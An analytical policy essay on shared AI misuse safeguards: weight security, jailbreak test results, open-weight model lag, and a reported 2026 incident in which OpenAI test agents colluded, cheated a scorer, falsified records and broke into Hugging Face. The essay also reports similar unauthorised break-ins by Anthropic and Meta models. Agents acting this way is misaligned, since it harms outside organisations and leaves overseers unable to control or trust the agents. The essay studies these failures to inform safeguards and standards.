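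The companies were well below that in 2025. AI Lab Watch thought the models of the time needed level 3, because criminals might steal and publish the weights. Google DeepMind claimed level 2. Anthropic said it was highly protected against organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Outsiders can often break in by taking over an insider's account. OpenAI gave no substantial details. xAI claimed it could keep out motivated attackers without state backing, which AI Lab Watch found very implausible. The companies may have improved since, but outsiders have less evidence about security than about filters, which anyone with an account can test.

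AI Lab Watch also argued that even a company devoted to safety shouldn't build level 5 security alone, partly because less careful rivals would overtake it. That makes weight security a natural candidate for a common standard, though it would be among the most expensive parts.

### What independent tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked with companies to attack their safeguards since 2023. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests to the same model. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one in every system they had tested.

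Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a public jailbreak. The later model took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Protection also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) put the time needed to bypass safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably safer. Across the models in one public competition, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much money and effort a developer puts into them. A capable model from a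 company with little interest in safeguards can therefore be almost as exposed as a much older one.

Cyber safeguards have been tested less thoroughly in public. According to The Decoder, a news site, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the released version kept AISI from checking how well the final ones worked.

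FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published the most direct comparison of companies in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software that recombined them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking. They then estimated what an attacker using the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

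Finding a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the areas and $24 for hacking alone. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

These results are compatible with AISI's. AISI used experts who could invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort and combines existing ones. FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models. FAR.AI also tested only some of the known attacks. Its figures are therefore better for ranking the four companies than for judging whether any of them is safe enough.

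Neither organisation measured how much harm a successful jailbreak would do. AISI warns that a model may give a forbidden answer that is wrong, or that a novice could not use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of conversations between novices and AI models during a 2025 laboratory trial, in which the models often gave incorrect advice. An unreliable model is still dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker who can spot the errors, so these findings are reassuring mainly about novices.

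### A minimum that companies could share

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its results. The standard lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, all of which other companies' models already withstand in normal use. FAR.AI says that failing would show a developer had neglected defences its competitors use, though a model that passed could still be insecure.

A standard of this kind suits companies that disagree about methods because it requires a result, which one company could achieve with filters and another by removing data. It also avoids the dispute over loss of control, because a company can accept that its model shouldn't fall to a $58 attack whatever it believes about misalignment. However, developers can prepare for a fixed list of attacks and remain vulnerable to others. FAR.AI held back some attacks and intends to update the standard, but somebody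 would have to pay for that work and decide which attacks to add.

Developers would also need to report their results in the same way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks and publish how often they block harmless questions, so that a company can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. It also recommends separate results for each service that sells a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different services. UK AISI made similar proposals in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

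Another measure, a system for reporting jailbreaks, is still only a recommendation. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that researchers who find one lack a safe and reliable way to report it. Gleave runs FAR.AI and knows the problem first-hand. The software industry built reporting systems for security flaws decades ago, and AI companies could adopt something similar at little cost and without revealing how their filters work.

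### The fifth service

Weakest-link protection depends on the least careful participant. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described it in 1983 with the example of a low-lying island whose residents each build a section of the sea wall. Water comes in over the lowest section, so a resident who builds higher than the others gains nothing. AI services are only partly like the island, because attackers have to search for the least protected one.

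Suppose 100 people want dangerous help from five equally capable AI services, with 20 people using each one. Without safeguards, all 100 get it. Then four of the services start to block 95% of these requests, while the fifth blocks none. If everyone stays where they are, one person gets help from each of the four protected services and 20 get it from the fifth, for a total of 24. If everyone moves to the fifth service, all 100 still get help.

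The true number is probably between these extremes. If half of the 76 people who were refused try the fifth service, 38 more get help, which brings the total to 62, a fall of 38%.

The example also suggests that more effort would do the most good at the fifth company. If the four careful companies improved their filters from 95% to 99%, the total would fall only from 24 to about 21, even if no attackers switched services. If the fifth company blocked half of dangerous help, the total would fall to 14. And if every attacker had already moved to the fifth company, better filters at the other four would achieve nothing, while a filter at the fifth that worked half the time would still stop 50 people. This is the main argument for a common minimum standard, because without one the careful companies are in effect spending money to send attackers to the fifth.

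To switch models, an attacker has to find out which service is weakest and open another account, or learn to run a model himself. According to FAR.AI, he may give up or attract the attention of security staff before he finds a vulnerable model. Some people will stop at the first refusal, but price will not discourage many. UK AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 on Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

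The fifth service may also be less capable than the others. Suppose all 100 people would prefer the four strong services, which now refuse 95 of them. If those 95 all move to the fifth service, and its help is worth half as much, the total value of the help falls from 100 to 52.5. Strong safeguards on the best models can therefore be worthwhile even when unprotected alternatives exist, as long as those alternatives are clearly worse.

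A service with weak safeguards can also lead other developers to lower their standards. The frameworks that AI Lab Watch quoted in 2025 included several clauses allowing for this. Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announced the change, didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remained more protective than the competitor.

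If no attackers have moved to the fifth service, and the four protected services respond to it by blocking only 10% of dangerous help, the number of people who get help rises from 24 to 92. OpenAI's first condition ought to prevent this while most attackers stay put, because its filters are still stopping people. Once nearly all of them have moved, the filters stop hardly anyone and the condition is easy to meet. The clause makes sense as a rule for one company, because it would let OpenAI relax its safeguards once they had stopped working, but it does nothing to bring the fifth company up to the others' standard.

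### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models are the hardest case of the fifth service, because their developers cannot close an account or add a filter after release. These models are less capable than the best closed models, and several organisations have tried to measure the gap.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than when it last measured the gap in October 2025. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months therefore depends a good deal on how it is calculated.

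AISI tested the models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. AISI also had the models attack the simulated 32-step company network ten times. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

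The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of AISI. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. According to Signal and Syntax, a site that summarizes AI research, CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
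| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the most out of them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in narrower tests, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. But in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it still trailed the leading American models at hacking.

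### What a floor buys

If the weakest closed service is easy to break, an attacker can get close to the best available abilities on the day of release for about $58. If every closed service met a common minimum, the attacker would have to be skilled at jailbreaking or wait for an open-weight model, which on present figures would take about four to eight months.

AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders have an ability that attackers can't easily get. Each new ability creates a new buffer, as long as open models lag behind. Filters that only delay misuse can therefore be worth paying for year after year, if someone uses the time to prepare.

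In cybersecurity, people can use the lag before open models catch up to find flaws in their own systems, as Anthropic's partners did with its Mythos models. If the usual lag held, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its measurements don't show whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A hospital or water company may also need more than four months to replace old software.

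A few months would help less against a pandemic, because nobody can vaccinate a population against an unknown virus in that time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards on individual models may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without them, and it considers defences outside the models especially important in that case. For example, an attacker building a virus may need to order DNA, and the companies that make it can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025, the Forum noted that no law required them to do this. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Such checks work against people using any AI model, including a stolen or unprotected one. In biology, the delay is most useful if governments use it to put measures like these in place.

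Theft or distillation could shorten the delay. If thieves published a leading model's weights, the delay would end at once. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Zhipu AI had built GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Zhipu AI did not reply to Axios. If they are right, closed services are helping their competitors catch up, and monitoring accounts for large-scale copying would protect the delay as well as the companies' profits. A floor that covered filters but left out theft and distillation would not protect the delay well.

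The lag also limits what a company's filters can achieve. When a good open model is available, filters on a closed one can only prevent misuse of abilities that the open model lacks. Partly for this reason, AI Lab Watch considers misuse through the companies' own services a fairly small problem and stolen weights a larger one.

### The case for open weights

The leading open models offer little resistance to misuse. AISI says that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past this by asking again. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety. This is partly the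 developers' choice, since they could have trained the models to refuse more firmly. But users can reverse such training on any model whose weights they hold, including American ones.

Supporters of open release have good arguments. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, lists several benefits. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone, adapt the model to its work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, and some of AISI's own safety research depends on this. Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power also supports open release.

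Nvidia and Microsoft argue in a joint paper, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes, that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". Open and closed models share many dangers, and how those dangers arise depends on what people use the model for and what controls surround it. A bank that runs an open model with its own filters and monitoring may be safer than one that uses a closed model carelessly. Nvidia and Microsoft advise companies to check that a model's files match the ones its developer published, in case someone has tampered with the copy, and to add the controls that a closed service would have supplied.

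That advice is sound for a bank, which wants the controls, but a terrorist who downloads the same model has no reason to install any. Nvidia and Microsoft concede that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once the weights are public. They are discussing the risk to the organisation using the model, while critics of open release object to the risk to everyone else. AISI adds that release cannot be undone. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict it the same day, but copies of an open model stay in circulation.

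Zuckerberg's argument answers the objection more directly, because he accepts that bad actors will have powerful AI and expects everyone else's AI to keep them in check. This is much more plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first, than for biological weapons, where having a capable model doesn't protect anyone from a virus. A common minimum standard could reasonably be stricter about open models with dangerous biological abilities than about those with hacking abilities. Meta itself has not fully acted on this argument, since Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark model as available only through Meta's own service.

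OpenAI has tried a test that open-weight developers could adopt. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biology. This gave OpenAI evidence that releasing the weights would add little danger even if no safeguard survived.

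A developer can pass the test without monitoring anyone, whatever it believes about misalignment. If a model fails, a closed service can add filters and release it anyway, but an open-weight developer would have to remove the hazardous knowledge, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, or keep the weights private until the rest of the world had better defences. A laboratory that attracts users by giving away strong models would lose more from such a rule than any closed competitor.

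## AI systems that cause harm nobody asked for

Filters, identity checks and account monitoring mainly defend against people who want dangerous help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems although nobody had asked them to. Developers who adopt common misuse safeguards would have to decide whether their agreement covers such an attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers. It left out some of the safeguards it gives customers because it wanted to measure everything the agents could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

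Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach, and others found it. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

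According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies as staging posts, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

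OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" and identifies four causes. The agents cheated, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The 198 tasks (22%) that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating, which probably made further cheating more likely.

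METR's investigators describe a narrower motive, saying the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent got its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR's evidence is limited because its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

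Some agents recognized that they were doing something wrong. One stopped because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then resumed when another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations since April, from test environments that wrongly had internet access. Infosecurity Magazine counts a fourth case. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular, a testing contractor, mistakenly connected the model to the internet. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

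### How a misuse standard would classify the attack

Anterola and colleagues define misuse risks as those in which an AI system assists a human actor in causing harm. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to harm Hugging Face, so the attack by OpenAI's model was not misuse under that definition. OpenAI's "High" cyber rating requires safeguards before release, but OpenAI had no plans to release this model. California's Senate Bill 53 covers cyberattacks by unsupervised models, but the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

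Hugging Face could not classify the attack at first. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and learned only later that an OpenAI test had caused it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Whatever the motive, Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and replace its stolen credentials.

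Developers also disagree about what to call these events. OpenAI describes its agents' behaviour as misaligned. METR (2025) had earlier attributed this kind of cheating to misalignment, because the AI systems knew users did not want it and cheated anyway. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so the models took real companies for part of the exercise.

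Anthropic's explanation best fits its newest model, which stopped once it realized its target was real. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well. In all four runs where it attacked one of the companies, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the systems were real but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

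Misuse testing created the danger at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. To measure how much its model could help a hacker, a company has to tell the model to break into something and give it plenty of time and few restrictions. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Anterola and colleagues propose a common cyber threshold that depends on a test under similar conditions.

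A common misuse standard that requires more such tests would therefore increase the risk of accidents unless it also required developers to contain the models they test. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Even a developer that doesn't worry about loss of control could accept all of them as the safe way to test for misuse. Rules for testing contractors would also reach several developers at once, since Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's all involved Irregular.

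### Safeguards that serve both purposes

Several safeguards work against both malicious people and misaligned systems, although developers have to apply them differently.

| Safeguard | Against a malicious person | Against a misaligned system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Finds accounts that keep seeking dangerous help | Finds dangerous steps in an agent's actions or written reasoning | Staff must run it everywhere and act on it |
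| Access limits | Reserve strong hacking tools for vetted users | Give each agent only the systems and passwords its task needs | Agents may find unknown flaws |
| Security against theft | Keeps thieves from copying the weights | Makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere | Agents start inside the company |
| Filters on requests and answers | Block dangerous help | Can block harmful steps by a released model | Often off in tests before release |

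Before the attack, OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but did not use it on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the system using what it learned from the attack.

OpenAI also had warnings from people and other tools, several of which are described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27, a security tool detected unusual activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.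 A common monitoring standard would need a similar rule, or companies could meet it with alerts that nobody acts on.

The safeguards OpenAI gives customers also seem to reduce misaligned behaviour. In a test OpenAI built after the attack, ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could cut a model's tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. At that rate, about seven agents might have joined the attack instead of 700. But one agent found the 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others, so even seven might have done serious damage.

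Access limits failed in a more ordinary way because OpenAI had given many test agents the same password to the software store. In May, agents used it to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Separate passwords would have made that harder, and they also limit what a thief can do with a stolen password. Vetting customers would have made no difference because no customer was involved.

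Security against theft of model weights is designed mainly to keep outsiders out. An AI agent working inside a company is more like an employee, with legitimate access to some systems and opportunities to reach others. Security standards don't always cover such insiders, and Anthropic's didn't in 2025. Protection against insiders is expensive, but it would do more than any other part of weight security to guard against both misuse and misalignment.

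Filters on customers' requests have the clearest limit, because they may not run when a company tests or uses its own models. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did, but it had turned them off for the tests, as OpenAI had. A company can also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Common safeguards that apply only to products on sale would miss all of that use. OpenAI's new policy requires it to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. Other companies could adopt that rule as a misuse safeguard, because an employee or an intruder could misuse an unreleased model too.

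Misuse safeguards can also obstruct people who are responding to a misaligned system. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. The team instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Companies could prevent such blocks by vetting security teams before they need help.

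### Automated AI research as a shared threshold

Anterola and colleagues do not count automated AI research as a misuse risk, but they think it would make misuse harder to prevent, because existing defences might not keep up with new models. They also think it might make new models harder to understand, which would increase the risk of losing control of them. A company that worries about only misuse or only loss of control therefore still has a reason to want a threshold for automated AI research.

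The three leading companies word their thresholds for AI speeding up AI progress differently. Anthropic's concerns a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the company's use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates.

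Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger, a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for at least three months. They argue that this covers the language of all three companies. They compare Anthropic's threshold with OpenAI's by the extra progress each implies. At double speed, a company makes two years of progress in one year, a gain of 12 months. At five times the normal speed, it makes 15 months of progress in three months, also a gain of 12 months.

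The comparison depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three. It also leaves out a large difference in timing, since a company whose progress doubled and stayed at that speed would meet Anthropic's first condition but never reach the common trigger. Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose the wording that requires the most advanced AI so that every company could accept it, and the resulting minimum is considerably weaker than Anthropic's own threshold.

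They would measure progress with Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They compare a company's latest leading model with one released at least three months earlier, convert the difference into points per year, and divide by the company's earlier rate. They try this on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the rate was about 44 points a year. Anthropic's earlier rate was about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times the earlier rate, well short of five times.

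A ratio of 2.7 is still above Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. On these figures, Anthropic's first condition was arguably met, leaving the question of whether automation had caused the acceleration. The figures are not proof, because they cover only two models and Anterola and colleagues had to read approximate scores from a published document, but they do show how far apart the thresholds are in practice. To reach the common trigger, Anthropic would need to gain about 20 points in three months, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's own version of the index, which uses a somewhat different set of tests.

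The trigger also measures progress that a company made before its newest model could help with research, so that model may already be speeding up the work when the company reaches the trigger. Anterola and colleagues regard this as caution that should make the trigger easier to accept, but it also means the trigger gives little warning. A company could avoid reaching the trigger by delaying a release, and Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits to prevent that.

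Even if the companies accepted the trigger, they might disagree about what to do after crossing it. Google DeepMind links its threshold to a level of security against theft. A company that feared sabotage by the AI systems doing its research would want to monitor and restrict those systems. A common threshold could require both, but a company worried only about misuse might object to the cost of the monitoring.

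### A rule against conduct

Companies could avoid arguing about causes by banning particular acts. The White House accord of September 2026 includes such a commitment, against models hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. The word "unintended" is awkward, since a criminal who tells a model to attack a bank intends the attack. A clearer rule would forbid models from entering a computer system without its owner's permission. That would cover the criminal's attack, the agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's and Meta's misconfigured tests, while allowing a security engineer to test a client's network.

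Developers can accept this rule without a theory of misalignment. OpenAI can blame its models' training, and Anthropic can blame a faulty test environment, but both have to admit that their models entered systems without permission. Investigators would not have to decide whether the agents did so to get answers or to understand the scorer. Zuckerberg could agree to the rule as readily as Amodei, although they disagree about how competition affects alignment.

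The rule works only if someone discovers the break-in. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic found incidents from April only when it reviewed its records in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies that kept poor records would seem to obey the rule best, so it would also need to require companies to keep logs, review them and report what they contain.

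Enforcing a ban only after a model breaks it is also too late for the most serious harms. Companies can replace stolen credentials, but nobody could undo an attack that shut down hospitals or released a virus. For harms like these, a ban has to rely on tests that predict how a model will behave.

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour, even when a model conceals nothing. In Anthropic's review, six runs out of 141,006 involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If that were a model's true rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of finding no break-ins. The real rate is uncertain because Anthropic's runs covered different models and tasks.

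A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's cases, its Mythos 5 model attacked real systems partly because it had convinced itself that they were simulated. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will behave well only in simulations, and such a model would be harder to catch. The agents at OpenAI tried to falsify records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's investigation, reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents had inserted deliberately. All the examples he saw were small trials that were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but a company that relies on automatic scorers to enforce a rule on conduct could be fooled in the same way.

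METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. A rule on conduct does not require this, and a company could comply by blocking the route its agents had used. OpenAI is going further by training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It expects that future incidents may not resemble this one. A list of banned acts would protect people only against the kinds of harm it names.

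## Which risks the joint commitments cover

AI developers have made joint safety commitments since 2023, and legislators have built on some of them. Most of these texts mention loss of control in some form, although we would expect them to cover weapons and hacking and omit loss of control if disagreement about misalignment were the main obstacle to agreement. They differ much more in how precisely they describe this risk and in the consequences for companies that ignore the commitments.

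### Promises from 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, they promised to test their systems for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and self-replication, and to share information about risks and attempts to bypass safeguards. A model that can self-replicate could copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. The commitments therefore covered loss of control as well as weapons from the start, but only through this one narrow ability.

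Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese laboratories did not. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from malicious actors, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A model's learned ability to evade monitoring might count as such a capability. The Forum's most detailed joint work, including its biological threshold and its list of safeguards, concerns misuse.

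Such sharing helps most when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the other companies can fix theirs before an attacker tries it on them. It doesn't help companies outside the group. Grok was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's comparison, and its developer was not a member. But membership doesn't guarantee good safeguards, since Google helped found the Forum and its model was also cheap to break. The Forum has not published any penalty for members that fail to share a flaw they know about.

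The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in more companies. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce enough.

The Seoul commitments let each company choose which severe risks to set thresholds for and how much risk is too much. Google DeepMind could include misaligned systems and Cohere could leave them out, and both would still comply. This freedom made the commitments easy to sign but also hard to break. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, but whether that breached the Seoul commitments depends on limits that Anthropic sets for itself.

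The duty to publish was clearer. The companies had to publish their frameworks by an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but METR had still found none from Zhipu AI in December 2025. The commitments set no penalties.

### The European code and the California law

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it get a recognized way to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. For the most capable models, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company that doubts it will ever lose control of its models must still assess the possibility and explain its conclusion.

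Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the code. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright.

These refusals are poor evidence of a dispute about misalignment. xAI accepted the chapter that lists loss of control, so its objections were about something else. Meta objected to legal overreach, and nine months later it added loss of control to its own framework, although the code did not oblige it to.

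Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it, as it does to any developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe. The Act's exemptions for smaller open-source models don't cover the most capable ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides publishing their safety frameworks, large developers must report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States*. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and must meet the law's threshold for casualties or for damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

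- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the law's weapons clause is plainly about misuse. The hacking clause leaves out attacks that people supervise, but it would cover an agent that attacked hospitals without being told to. It would probably also cover a criminal who launched an agent and left it to work alone, which is misuse too. The hacking clause is therefore aimed more at AI systems that act alone than at the people who use them, the opposite of what the companies' supposed consensus would suggest.

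Companies must report some incidents in which nobody was hurt. For example, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that in about 26 minutes, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more to it.

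Other states are adding their own requirements. According to Tam, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would set national requirements for audits or for a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none has passed.

The American government has also restricted access to models without relying on any of these texts. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a June 2026 federal directive requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way past their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The shutdown almost certainly cost Anthropic more than California's largest fine for a single violation.

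### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* prints the main passages. Each company agreed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that its models "do not hack or ...". The second commitment responded to the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

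Each company must also have an internal team to check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

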